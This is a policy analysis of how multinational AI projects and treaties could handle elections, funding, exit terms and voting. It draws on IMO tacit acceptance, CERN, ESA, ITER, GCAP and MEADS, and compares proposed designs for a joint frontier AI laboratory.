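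Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said at its June meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reported. Less than two weeks earlier, the US government had cut off foreigners from Fable and Mythos. A State Department representative saw no contradiction between American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies. In November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain and Japan, signed a further declaration on securing AI supply chains, with working groups on security, innovation policy and AI adoption, according to Anews.

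Several countries belong to rival groups. Kazakhstan, already in both Pax Silica and WAICO, also signed the September call. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 WAICO members, of which only Kenya is also a founding member of the institute network. Belonging to both is easy while neither requires much of its members. If WAICO and the institutes adopted incompatible testing methods, Kenya would have to choose one or pay for both.

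The United States and China also announced direct talks on AI on 26 September, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Both belong to the G20, and Burnham wants to put AI at the front of the group's agenda when Britain chairs it in 2027. But even the Paris signatories don't all want identical rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

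### Tacit acceptance, or silence as consent

Shipping regulators found a way to update shared rules without waiting for every government to act. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees SOLAS, a treaty on ship safety. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of member governments formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

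The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amended standard takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. For most technical rules, it works like this:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the members consider it.
2. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts it if two-thirds of the treaty's members present and voting agree. At least a third of all the members must be present.
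3. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period that the committee chooses, but never less than one year.
4. Governments can object during that time. If more than a third do, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage, the amendment fails.
5. Otherwise, it takes effect six months later for every member that has not objected.

A government that needs more time can usually postpone applying the rule for up to a year. Changes to the treaty's main articles still need formal acceptance.

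The procedure can be fairly quick. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The IMO adopted new safety rules for such ferries in April 1988, and they took effect 18 months later, in October 1989, which is the shortest interval the treaty allows.

Changing the default helps because a government busy with an election or coalition talks doesn't have to do anything to accept an amendment, so it no longer holds up the others. Suppose seven of ten states must accept an amendment. If each independently has a 50% chance of completing formal acceptance in time, the amendment has only a 17% chance of taking effect on schedule. Under tacit acceptance, it fails only if at least four states object. If each independently has a 10% chance of objecting, the amendment has about a 99% chance of taking effect.

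#### Would it work for AI?

The main weakness appears when the states disagree about what the rule is for. If each then has a 40% chance of objecting, the chance of success falls to 38% by the same calculation. An amendment that divisive might not even get the two-thirds vote it needs for adoption.

In October 2025 the IMO's members met to adopt a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships, which would also have taken effect by tacit acceptance. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it, and the members voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year. Almost everyone wants ferries to be safe, but governments disagreed about whether ships should pay for their emissions at all. Rules that could stop the release of a frontier model look more like the emissions charge than the ferry rules.

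The AI industry is also more concentrated than shipping. If the objection rule counted compute instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block any amendment alone. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers. A rule that counted only states would remove that veto, but the United States could still object and stay outside, and the standard would then not apply in the country where most of the leading developers work.

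Port inspectors help solve this problem in shipping. They can detain a foreign ship that breaks the rules, even if its home country never accepted those rules. Governments could similarly bar companies from selling untested models in their markets. That would influence a developer that wants European or Japanese customers. But a model can do damage before anyone sells it, and inspectors can't walk into a data centre in another country.

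Speed is easier to fix. At the latest rate, METR's time horizons would double five times in eighteen months, and the IMO now usually brings SOLAS amendments into force only once every four years. An AI treaty could use much shorter periods. But if it allowed only 60 days for objections, a government might spend the whole period in coalition talks, as Germany's would have done in 2021, and the others could infer very little from its silence. Six months would cover most such gaps, and emergency amendments could expire unless governments confirmed them later.

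Some parliaments will dislike being bound by a rule they never voted on, which is a good reason to limit what governments can change this way. The method suits the settings for a common hacking test, the categories for reporting incidents and the format for publishing results, because governments mostly want the same thing from these and specialists will need to revise them often. The level of danger at which a developer must stop is a political choice, so governments should have to accept it explicitly.

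They would also need a treaty to attach the procedure to, which neither the institute network nor the Paris call has. WAICO has one, but The Business Times reports that none of its first 29 signatories came from the G7 or the EU. Until more governments are willing to sign such a treaty, the institutes can use a voluntary version in which each new test method becomes the network's default on a set date unless a member asks for more time.

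## Funding guarantees, exit terms and decision rules in joint bodies

Tacit acceptance can keep shared rules up to date while governments are busy, but a joint project also needs their money every year. States have written treaties to arrange such funding since the 1950s. The treaties behind CERN, the European Space Agency (ESA), ITER and the GCAP fighter differ a good deal on who must pay, who may leave and who decides.

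### Promising money for more than a year

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's share of the particle physics laboratory's budget on that country's average national income over three years. Members set the scale of shares for three years at a time by a two-thirds vote. If a country's income falls by 10% in one year, its average falls by only about 3%, and its share stays the same until the next scale. Governments therefore don't renegotiate shares whenever a new finance minister takes office.

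CERN's members vote on the total budget every year, since the formula does not fix it, and each national parliament must still provide the cash. A member loses its vote only if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous year combined, so it could miss a full year's payment and keep voting. Even above that limit, two-thirds of the members can let it vote if they think the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. A minister might argue that a hostile parliament put payment beyond the state's control, although the parliament is part of the state.

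CERN's record is good but not perfect. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. In 1996, two years after the members approved the Large Hadron Collider, Germany wanted to pay less because reunification was expensive, and the members cut the budget. CERN borrowed to keep building. It has an easier task than a frontier AI laboratory would, because 25 states share its budget of less than 1.5 billion Swiss francs a year.

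Under ESA's convention, members decide unanimously how much to spend over five years on the activities that all of them must fund, mainly science. Towards the end of the third year, they agree on a new five-year budget, which replaces the last two years of the old one. If the talks fail, they can use the figures already agreed for those two years. The EU's seven-year budget has no such overlap, so its governments are now negotiating against a deadline of December 2027.

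The drawback is that any one member can block an increase. ESA's members froze the science budget in 1995, and for years inflation reduced what it could buy.

Most of ESA's money goes to optional programmes, such as launchers and Earth observation. Formally, every member takes part unless it declares that it isn't interested, but in practice governments choose their contributions at ministerial meetings about every three years. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists the amounts they confirmed in Bremen in November 2025. They committed a record €22.1 billion, including funding for compulsory activities. A government not ready to commit can stay out of a new programme without stopping other governments from going ahead.

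ESA tries to place contracts in each country in proportion to what that country pays. The target ratio of contract share to contribution share is 1, and the members may not set the minimum below 0.8. This can send work to a more expensive supplier, but it gives companies in every country a reason to defend their country's contribution when a new government looks for savings.

### Borrowing against future pledges

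The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) turns long-term pledges into money that can be spent immediately. Since 2006, donor governments have signed legally binding pledges to pay it fixed sums every year, in some cases for 20 years. IFFIm sells bonds backed by these pledges and passes the proceeds to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. It then uses the donors' payments to repay the bondholders.

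Suppose the partners in a joint AI laboratory pledged €100 million a year for ten years. At 4% interest, the laboratory could borrow about €811 million at the start, and the other €189 million would cover the interest. Having the money early is valuable when the cost of a leading training run more than doubles every year. But the partners would still be paying for any chips bought with the loan long after newer ones had replaced them. Borrowing makes more sense for buildings and power connections, or over a shorter period, such as five years, when the same annual payments would support a loan of about €445 million.

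This method protects a project partly because a government that breaks a pledge behind a bond alarms investors who may also lend to it, whereas one that skips an ordinary contribution upsets a few foreign ministries. Parliaments must still approve the instalments, and some governments will not or cannot sign such long pledges. The United States never joined IFFIm and paid Gavi from its annual budgets. In June 2025 its health secretary announced that it would stop paying. An IFFIm donor that changed its mind would still owe the rest of its pledge.

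### How long a partner must stay

Exit terms give the remaining partners time to adjust. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) contains ITER's exit terms. The *Convention on the Establishment of the "Global Combat Air Programme"* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which the three GCAP governments signed in December 2023, contains GCAP's.

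| Joint body | Earliest notice | When exit takes effect | What a leaver still owes | How members settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | After the treaty's first seven years | End of the financial year after the year of notice | Contributions until it leaves | International Court of Justice, unless they agree on another method |
| ESA | After the first six years | As for CERN | Its share of payments under contract authority already used | Binding arbitration, unless they agree on another method |
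| ITER | After the first ten years; the European host may not leave | As for CERN | Its full share of construction, and of decommissioning if it leaves during operation | Talks and mediation; arbitration only if those involved agree |
| GCAP | Any time, after consultation | Normally 12 months after notice | Commitments up to its exit, set out in a separate arrangement, and any outstanding costs | Consultation |

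Under CERN's rule, the notice period is between one and two years. A government that gives notice on 31 December leaves 12 months later, while one that gives notice the next day must stay for 24. Because every exit takes effect at the end of a financial year, the other members have at least one full budget round to replace the money.

GCAP's twelve-month notice period may be slightly too short for the remaining partners to budget for a departure. If Italy gave notice on 10 January 2027, it could leave on 10 January 2028. Japan's cabinet would already have settled its draft budget for the year starting in April 2027, so Japan's next regular chance to pay more would come in April 2028, almost three months after Italy left. Japan could cover the gap with a supplementary budget, or the partners could agree that exits take effect only on 31 March.

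Members of a joint body can stop paying even when they are barred from leaving. ITER's ten-year ban on withdrawal had been in force for two months when Congress refused to fund the American contribution for 2008.

Notice periods can also serve non-financial purposes. *Article XV*, from If Anyone Builds It, is part of a proposed treaty against dangerous AI. It would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and help inspectors certify that it could not build such systems after leaving. A state that wants to leave in order to build them would have little reason to help. A joint project with its own frontier model faces a similar problem over what happens to the copies that a former partner already holds.

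### When an exit charge changes the decision

Suppose a new government still owes 100 for a joint project that it values at 70. It loses 30 if it stays. With no exit charge it would leave. If the charge is 20 it still leaves, because losing 20 is better than losing 30, but if the charge is 40 it stays. In general, a government stays when:

exit charge > remaining payments − value of the project to that government

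If the exit charge is exactly 30, the government has no preference between staying and leaving. The charge needed to keep a partner usually falls as the project advances, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. Once the government has only 60 left to pay, it will stay without any charge, provided it still values the finished project at 70.

Partners should base an exit charge on the harm a departure would cause them, such as cancelled contracts and the cost of finding another supplier. A higher charge can keep a government in a project that is no longer worth its share of the cost. Suppose a government would save 30 by leaving, and its departure would cost the other partners 20. Together they are better off if it leaves. A charge of 20 would compensate the others and let it go, but a charge of 40 would make it stay. If its departure would cost the others 50, a charge of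 50 would rightly keep it in.

### MEADS, the missile system that America paid for but didn't want

The Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) is an example of how a very high exit charge can affect a joint program. The United States, Germany and Italy were developing it to replace older missiles, including the American and German Patriot systems. Their 2005 agreement capped development costs at $4 billion, with the United States paying $2.3 billion.

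By late 2010 the Medium Extended Air Defense System project needed another 30 months and at least $974 million more from the United States. Production had slipped from 2007 to 2018 at the earliest. In February 2011 the Office of the Secretary of Defense announced in its *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) Fact Sheet* (2011) that the United States would not buy the system but would pay the rest of its agreed share, about $804 million, to finish prototypes and tests.

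Leaving would have cost about as much as staying. John McHugh, the secretary of the army, told senators that a country leaving before the planned "proof of concept" had to pay everything it would have paid up to that point. He put the cost at more than $800 million, Rutherford reported in Defense Daily, and David Ahern, another Pentagon official, had heard a figure of $846 million. At that figure, leaving would have cost $42 million more than staying. Ahern (2011), in *Ballistic Missile Defense Program Progress*, told Congress that the project's record might ordinarily have made it a candidate for cancellation, but that the United States would gain more from finishing the tests than from paying to stop them.

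That comparison changed as the work went on. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon report of April 2012 put the cost of leaving at about $348 million, while the administration was requesting $400.9 million for the final year. Leaving would have saved about $53 million, or 13% of the request. By the example's reasoning, the United States should have stayed only if the final year's work was worth at least that much to it.

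Congress disagreed, and an act signed on 2 January 2013 barred the final payment. On 29 January the German and Italian defence ministries (2013) wrote to the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, that they would have to treat non-payment as withdrawal. They expected the United States to pay the resulting contract costs and put the damage to their countries at more than $400 million. In March, Congress provided the money after all. LegiScan's *US SB680* (2013), which summarises a failed bill to take it back, gives the sum as $380.9 million. According to Defense Daily, Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, told the allies in April that they would get the money, less an automatic budget cut of under 10%.

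The exit charge was only part of the reason the spending bill funded MEADS. Shalal-Esa reports in *Stop-gap spending measure funds MEADS missile defense* that American and allied officials had also warned of trouble between Washington and its allies. *'Missile to nowhere' survives* (2013) attributes the funding mostly to jobs. Lockheed Martin employed 235 people in New York state on the system's radar, and Chuck Schumer, one of the state's senators, lobbied the leaders who controlled the bill.

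An exit charge can keep a partner paying for a joint system, but it can't make anyone buy the result. The money paid for successful MEADS tests but did not save MEADS as a joint system. In 2015 Germany chose MEADS as the basis of its future air defences, with a target of replacing Patriot by 2025 (AIN, *Germany Selects MEADS Air Defense System*, 2015). Six years later it shelved the plan without formally cancelling it and turned to upgrading its Patriots (Defense News, *Germany shelves new anti-missile weapon and turns to drone defense*, 2021).

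### A charge the legislature may refuse to pay

An exit charge deters a government from leaving only if the government expects to pay it. Suppose the charge is 40 but the legislature has only a 50% chance of approving the payment. The expected cost of leaving is 20, so the government in the example leaves. If the legislature is certain to refuse, a charge of 400 has no more effect than a charge of 40, apart from the damage to the country's reputation.

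This is a serious weakness, because a legislature that has just refused to fund a project is unlikely to fund the penalty for leaving it. During the MEADS dispute, Inside Defense reported that a House committee wanted the Pentagon to remind the two allies that only Congress could promise them American taxpayers' money.

Legal remedies offer limited help. ESA's members can take each other to binding arbitration, whereas ITER's can do so only if the parties to the dispute agree, and GCAP's can only consult. Even after losing in arbitration, a state would normally need an appropriation before it could pay the award.

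A deposit avoids the second vote. If each partner paid 35 at the start and got it back when the project was finished, the new government would lose 35 by leaving and 30 by staying, so it would stay. The legislature would have no control over money it had already paid. At 4% interest, each partner would give up 1.4 a year in interest. Getting a legislature to approve the deposit is harder, but a refusal would give the partners useful information before they start building.

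The risk of losing assets can also deter a partner from leaving. For example, a partner with chips in another country's data centre could forfeit them. This would not deter the host, because the data centre is on its own territory. It may also be hard to collect anything from a partner that contributes mostly in kind. ITER says its members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as components, systems or buildings. The other members can demand a missing magnet, but billing the partner for it would not help if nobody else could make one.

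### Deciding while some governments can't

A joint body also needs to be able to act while a member is in coalition talks. The easiest way is to leave routine decisions to its own staff. Members of CERN, ESA and ITER appoint a director-general for a fixed term, and neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from a government. ITER's director-general serves a five-year term, renewable once. People who know the project therefore stay when ministers change, which would have helped AUKUS Pillar II after Britain replaced its entire team.

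GCAP's arrangement is weaker on this point. Most of the agency's staff are officials from the three governments, and only such officials can hold key posts. They probably understand their own ministries better than outsiders, but a new minister may find it easier to recall them.

A director can spend only the money that members have provided. Delegation helps most when members state in advance what the director may do without asking them, such as buying newer chips than the plan specified or moving a training run to another site. If every such change needs approval from seven members, the director has little practical independence.

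Voting rules matter more for large decisions. Suppose seven partners are each unable to decide anything for an eighth of the time because of an election or a policy review. If these periods are independent, all seven can act at once only 39% of the time, but at least five, enough for a two-thirds majority, can act 95% of the time. The five would still have to agree, but they would not have to wait until the other partners could act.

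Small differences in the wording of a voting rule can determine whether an abstention helps block a budget. CERN's annual budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, so a caretaker government can abstain without blocking it. ESA's needs two-thirds of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

A majority can adopt a budget more easily than it can make an outvoted member pay for it. ITER's members deal with this by requiring unanimity for the total budget and each member's share. If they can't reach consensus on an annual budget within that total, they vote, and larger contributors' votes count for more. Europe pays 45.6% of construction costs and the other six members pay 9.1% each. Similar voting rules seem sensible for a joint AI project, since each legislature can decide the most it is willing to spend and leave the yearly details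 to the joint body.

The same choice arises in deciding how many signatories must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. CERN's treaty needed only seven ratifications, provided that Switzerland was among them and that the seven would pay at least 75% of the budget. ITER's treaty needed ratification by all seven signatories. Requiring every signatory to ratify lets the slowest one keep the treaty from taking effect, but it doesn't always take longer. CERN's treaty took 15 months to enter into force, while ITER's took 11.

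#### Choosing review dates

Partners can also fix the dates of major reviews years ahead, avoiding known elections. ESA's ministerial meetings suggest that having a deadline may be more useful than choosing a politically quiet time. Italy's government had been in office for only a month when ministers met in November 2022, but it still pledged about €3 billion. Officials had prepared the programmes beforehand, and a government that missed the meeting risked losing work for its companies.

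No regular date can avoid every election. If a country votes every fourth November and the partners hold a review every third November, the two will coincide once every 12 years. Moving the review to May avoids that country's elections but could clash with France's presidential election, which is held in the spring. Partners can at least avoid elections in the countries whose money or approval is essential, and agree that an early election elsewhere won't postpone the review.

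### Should one government be able to bind the next?

Long commitments take choices away from voters. ITER's ten-year ban on leaving covered five American congressional elections. The Senate voted 94–5 to end funding for MEADS, but Congress paid anyway. Voters who elect a government that promised to leave a project can reasonably ask why an agreement signed by its predecessor should prevent it from leaving.

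There are two good arguments for requiring a government that leaves to compensate its partners. Governments routinely bind their successors by issuing bonds, promising pensions and ordering warships. Voters in the other countries have also already paid, and they lose money if a partner can leave without compensating them. These arguments don't justify making departure impossible, and they are much weaker if the legislature never understood what it was agreeing to.

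Congress seems not to have understood the MEADS terms. Senator John McCain said in 2011 that he couldn't see why stopping should cost as much as continuing. McHugh couldn't say exactly who had negotiated the agreement, and the chair of the Senate committee said he would have his staff look into its history. Partners could avoid this by asking each legislature to vote on the exit terms before they take effect, with the maximum charge stated as a sum of money. A minister's signature alone shows little because ministers may sign in order to make their successors pay, as Harstad and Kessler argue.

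If a charge reflects the partners' real losses, voters can still choose to leave at a price their legislature accepted.

#### Keeping the institution and changing the machine

Long commitments can also keep partners funding an outdated design. The United States paid to finish MEADS prototypes after it had decided not to buy the system. This problem would be far worse for AI, because a plan can look outdated after nine months.

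CERN replaces its machines but keeps the organisation. Its members define each programme separately and can change the definition by a two-thirds vote. In 2000 CERN shut down its largest accelerator and used the tunnel for the Large Hadron Collider. Members of a joint AI laboratory could similarly make a long commitment to its staff, buildings and power supply, and much shorter ones to particular models.

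### Paying in stages

Funding a project in stages, with agreed technical tests for each, is a compromise between a ten-year promise and an annual vote. Partners commit firmly to one stage and decide on the next when they see the test results. GCAP's treaty provides for work in phases, but leaves the method of approving each phase to a separate arrangement.

MEADS had a test of this kind. After the main design review in August 2010, the partners had to assess whether they could still meet their aims at acceptable risk and within the agreed cost. They could not stay within the agreed cost, but the review was of limited use because failing it did not reduce the more than $800 million the United States would have to pay to leave.

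Under ESA's rules for optional programmes, a new phase needs the support of two-thirds of the participating states, and those states must provide at least two-thirds of the money. A state can drop out at that point, and normally owes only its share of the contracts already authorised for the current phase. Any participant may also leave if costs rise more than 20% above the agreed level for reasons other than inflation. The extra $974 million for MEADS was about 42% of the original American share, so a rule like ESA's would probably have let the United States leave in 2011 for much less.

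For an AI laboratory, a stage might last a year. The partners could require the laboratory to stay within 20% of its budget, pass a security inspection and build a model that scores within an agreed margin of the best public models on tests its staff have not seen. The target is relative because a fixed score would soon be too easy. If the laboratory meets these conditions, it receives money that the legislatures have already set aside for the next stage. If it fails, any partner can leave without a charge.

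Someone outside the project should run the tests, since a government that wants to leave would like a failure and a director who wants more money would like a pass. The partners should also use few stages. If a laboratory has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 41% chance of passing four in a row, and suppliers and researchers will consider that before they commit.

The tests should have fixed dates. If a stage ends only when the engineers finish a particular task, a delay can push the decision into a partner's election campaign. With a fixed date, the partners judge whatever the laboratory has built by then.

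## How proposed multinational AI projects handle elections and budgets

Researchers have published several designs for a joint frontier AI laboratory since 2024. They have written far more about who should belong to it than about what happens in its fourth year, when the initial funding has run out and some founding governments have lost elections. Most of them were arguing for a project rather than drafting a contract, so governments would have to fill these gaps before signing an agreement.

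### Five designs

An Oxford-led group, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed a joint project for "bridge powers", countries that have good AI researchers and some compute but can't individually keep up with the United States or China. Members would jointly run a few core facilities. Countries could join at different levels, from founding member to research partner. The group left most of the rules to the founders, so this is the least specified of the five designs.

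The most detailed European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank (called the International Center for Future Generations in 2024). It proposes a "CERN for AI" founded by EU states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) estimated the project's cost at €31.5 billion for 2025–2028. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out its boards, membership and legal form.

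Two other designs would put the United States in charge. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought working note by the philosopher Will MacAskill, includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" that would give the United States 52% of the votes. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He expects many of the details to be wrong and wrote them down so that others could criticise them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies, with the F-35 fighter programme as the closest model.

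Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. The model doesn't need a new intergovernmental body. Bostrom regards it as close to the present situation, but with better protection for investors.

### Intelsat's two agreements

The original Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), its founders started quickly because they put off the hardest questions.

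In August 1962 Congress provided for a company, COMSAT, to set up a communications satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Intelsat could launch its first satellite eight months later only because COMSAT had already ordered it. By 1969 the system covered every continent.

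The interim terms favoured the United States, and in return it had to convene a conference on permanent ones. The conference opened in February 1969, five weeks after Richard Nixon replaced Lyndon Johnson as president. Nixon's administration therefore inherited an organisation that already worked and a negotiation that the United States had promised to hold. The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. Intelsat could keep operating under the interim terms until then.

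Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but the permanent agreements capped its share at 40%. Basing shares on use had the same advantage as CERN's income formula.

Intelsat also had the advantage, rarely mentioned by its admirers in AI policy, that the US contribution did not depend on an annual vote in Congress. COMSAT held the American stake and had raised $200 million by selling shares to telephone companies and the public.

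The bargain behind the interim agreements may be harder to repeat for AI. Everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was willing to give up some later influence in exchange for a quick start. If it expects its lead in AI to grow, it has less reason to make that trade. Its allies also have more bargaining power this time, because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips. That could win them better terms, but Forethought warns that it could also slow the talks.

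### Who pays, and for how long

A CERN for AI would cost €10–12 billion a year, not far below the €13.6 billion the EU spends annually on all of Horizon Europe. Juijn and colleagues think it is unrealistic to take this much from the existing EU budget, and they doubt that governments would agree in time to give the EU new revenue of its own. The remaining options are joint borrowing, which the EU used on a much larger scale during the pandemic, and a pool of money from the Commission, governments and companies. Joint borrowing would settle most of the funding in one decision, but they add that the laboratory would then have to be designed to pay for itself, which is hard for an institution meant to take research risks.

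In their estimate, chips, networking and buildings account for €24.5 billion, or 78% of the total. Staff, energy and other running costs come to €7 billion, or about €2.3 billion a year. If governments pay for the hardware and buildings at the start, a later budget dispute threatens only the running costs. That protection lasts only until the chips need replacing, after about four years on average. Replacing the chips and networking at the same prices would cost another €18 billion.

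Petropoulos and colleagues recognise that three years of funding is not enough and suggest following CERN, whose members, they write, commit to fund it for at least seven years. But CERN's rule only stopped members from leaving during the treaty's first seven years and did not guarantee their funding. Under the same rule, members of a new AI laboratory could not leave for seven years, which is almost two generations of chips.

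Abecassis and colleagues also use CERN as a model, but for its proportional contributions. Members could contribute money, compute, data or researchers, and those that contributed less would face a mild penalty in the form of less access to the resulting models. The group warns against short-term funding but doesn't say how long a commitment should last.

Members of the Intelsat for AGI would buy shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, and would receive part of the profits. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That looks too high for a single run, since the growth rate in the bridge-power blueprint implies about $38 billion in 2030. However, Forethought wants the project's runs to be three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If a run ten times the size of the $38 billion one cost ten times as much, the American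 share would be almost $200 billion.

The draft treaty has no payment schedule and no rule for a year in which Congress approves too little money. In an ordinary company, a partner that doesn't contribute to a new funding round ends up with a smaller share. If partners raise $100 billion, including $52 billion from the United States, and then raise another $100 billion without it, the American stake falls from 52% to 26%, with no need for a lawsuit or a legislature's approval. But the draft fixes the US share at 52%, so this sanction would not work against the United States, whose missed payment would hurt most. The draft would be stronger if it had a chartered company like COMSAT hold the American stake.

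In the allied partnership, governments would probably borrow their contributions, and companies and large investors would supply the rest. Belfield argues that several governments making smaller bets might borrow more cheaply than one government making a huge bet. Their legislatures would still have to authorise the debt. Belfield acknowledges the F-35's reputation for delays and overruns, but puts its initial research and development at $400 billion, which is closer to the estimated cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet.

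The companies in Bostrom's proposal would need no new public money. Governments that wanted a stake could buy it through pension funds or sovereign wealth funds, which already have money to invest.

### Who can decide without asking national capitals

Abecassis and colleagues want appointed leaders to make quick decisions under the oversight of member states, but propose no voting rule. In the much more detailed proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues, an executive director could overrule and dismiss the other directors, and would report to a board of national representatives every three months. The board would stay out of daily work but would approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. These are likely to be the laboratory's most urgent decisions, and each would need approval from people who answer to a national government.

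Two features would limit the delay. Major decisions would need a supermajority, with votes partly weighted by investment, so one absent government could not usually block them. The board would also approve in advance a "Responsible Governance Plan" listing the changes to make when a model reaches a certain level of capability, such as stricter security clearances or an extra check before release. The laboratory could then carry out these steps during an election campaign in one of the countries, because the governments would already have agreed to them.

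Intelsat's interim agreements dealt with deadlock more directly. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so with the United States they could override a European veto. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A joint AI laboratory could copy the 60-day rule almost unchanged, which would give a government in coalition talks a fair chance to take part before the others could go ahead.

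The proposed Intelsat for AGI would give allies less control over money than the original Intelsat did. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes the choice of AI company and the release of models but not the budget, so the United States could set a budget that eight other founding members had to help pay for.

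The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. The United States has 52% and the other eight founders share 15%, so together they have 67%, barely enough. If one founder can't vote, the rest may need support from newer members. But if unsold shares don't count, the founders are the only voters at first, and the United States has 52/67 of the votes, or 78%, enough to decide alone. Forethought's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

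With the condition restored and unsold shares not counted, the United States and any five other founders could make a major decision. If each founder were unable to act an eighth of the time, as in the earlier example of a seven-member project, a major decision would be possible about 87% of the time. Almost all of the lost time would come from periods when the United States could not act.

In Bostrom's model, a company's directors and executives make the decisions without needing approval from any foreign ministry. But Bostrom also expects AI to advance too quickly for ordinary regulation. He suggests that officials might meet with the company regularly or work inside it, which would again involve at least one government.

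Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes another version of a CERN for AI in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing coalition of companies and countries would work together, but he warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to delay the joint one. An election would give that member a convenient excuse, because the other members could not easily tell whether its government was stalling or unable to decide. Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people who have no competing project to protect. A deadline like Intelsat's would be simpler and would work whatever the reason for the delay.

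### When a member elects a new government

The bridge-power blueprint, the CERN for AI and the Intelsat for AGI all lack a procedure for a member whose new government opposes the project, though their other rules would still affect the outcome.

In the CERN for AI, each state would nominate its own board member, but a supermajority would have to approve the choice. Petropoulos and colleagues intend this to keep the board efficient and widely supported. After an election, other members could also use it to reject a minister who had campaigned against the laboratory. The other members could suspend a state's votes or expel it for "deliberate obstruction". A government elected to cut spending on the project might reasonably say it was keeping a promise, so the founders would need to define obstruction narrowly enough to exclude votes against a budget.

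Their two expert boards would cope better with elections. Members would join and leave at different times, and members of one board would propose their own successors, so some people who understood the project would remain whatever happened in national politics.

The Intelsat for AGI would depend heavily on US elections, because a new president would take over 52% of the votes, and control of most decisions, on inauguration day. A partnership of bridge powers would face many more elections, but each would change the position of only one member. Abecassis and colleagues argue that partners with different interests would struggle to agree on a general refusal to share their models, so no single new government could cut off the others.

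MacAskill's main safeguards against an American change of mind are technical. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of all founding members would have access to "kill switches" for the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model, which could be decrypted only if two-thirds of them agreed. It is unclear from the draft whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one leader could, an election in any of the nine countries could give that power to someone who wanted to end the project.

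Bostrom describes a shutdown mechanism that no single country could use alone. Each participating country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the data centres would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. A government's silence would therefore count as a request to stop, whereas under tacit acceptance it counts as consent. Countries would have to assign the messages to permanent officials, or simultaneous political crises in several countries could shut down the computers by accident.

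The draft treaty is meant to be interim, like the first Intelsat agreements, which lasted eight and a half years. Permanent terms would follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If the treaty took effect in 2027, it could last 18 years and span five American presidential elections. An expert committee might have to decide when AGI had been developed, so nobody could choose a politically quiet year for negotiating the permanent terms.

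The F-35 programme suggests what could happen in an allied partnership. Canada's Liberal Party won the 2015 election after promising not to buy the jet. The new government held a new competition but kept paying to stay in the programme, and in 2023 it ordered 88 F-35s. Canada could change its mind twice because membership did not oblige it to buy the aircraft. A partner in an AI project might similarly keep paying for research while its new government decided whether to use the models.

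### How a member leaves

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. If a member wanted to leave, the partners would probably argue about what the founders had intended, at a time when trust between them was already low.

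The draft does include something close to an exit penalty. Countries that train large models without the project's permission would lose their share of its benefits and all AI-related trade with its members. This might deter New Zealand, but it would deter the United States much less, because half of the project's computers and much of the world's AI industry would be on US territory.

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend creating the laboratory as a joint undertaking, the EU legal form used for EuroHPC, which was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. They explain how to expel a member but specify no notice period or payment for a member that wants to leave, so the regulation creating the laboratory would have to set those terms.

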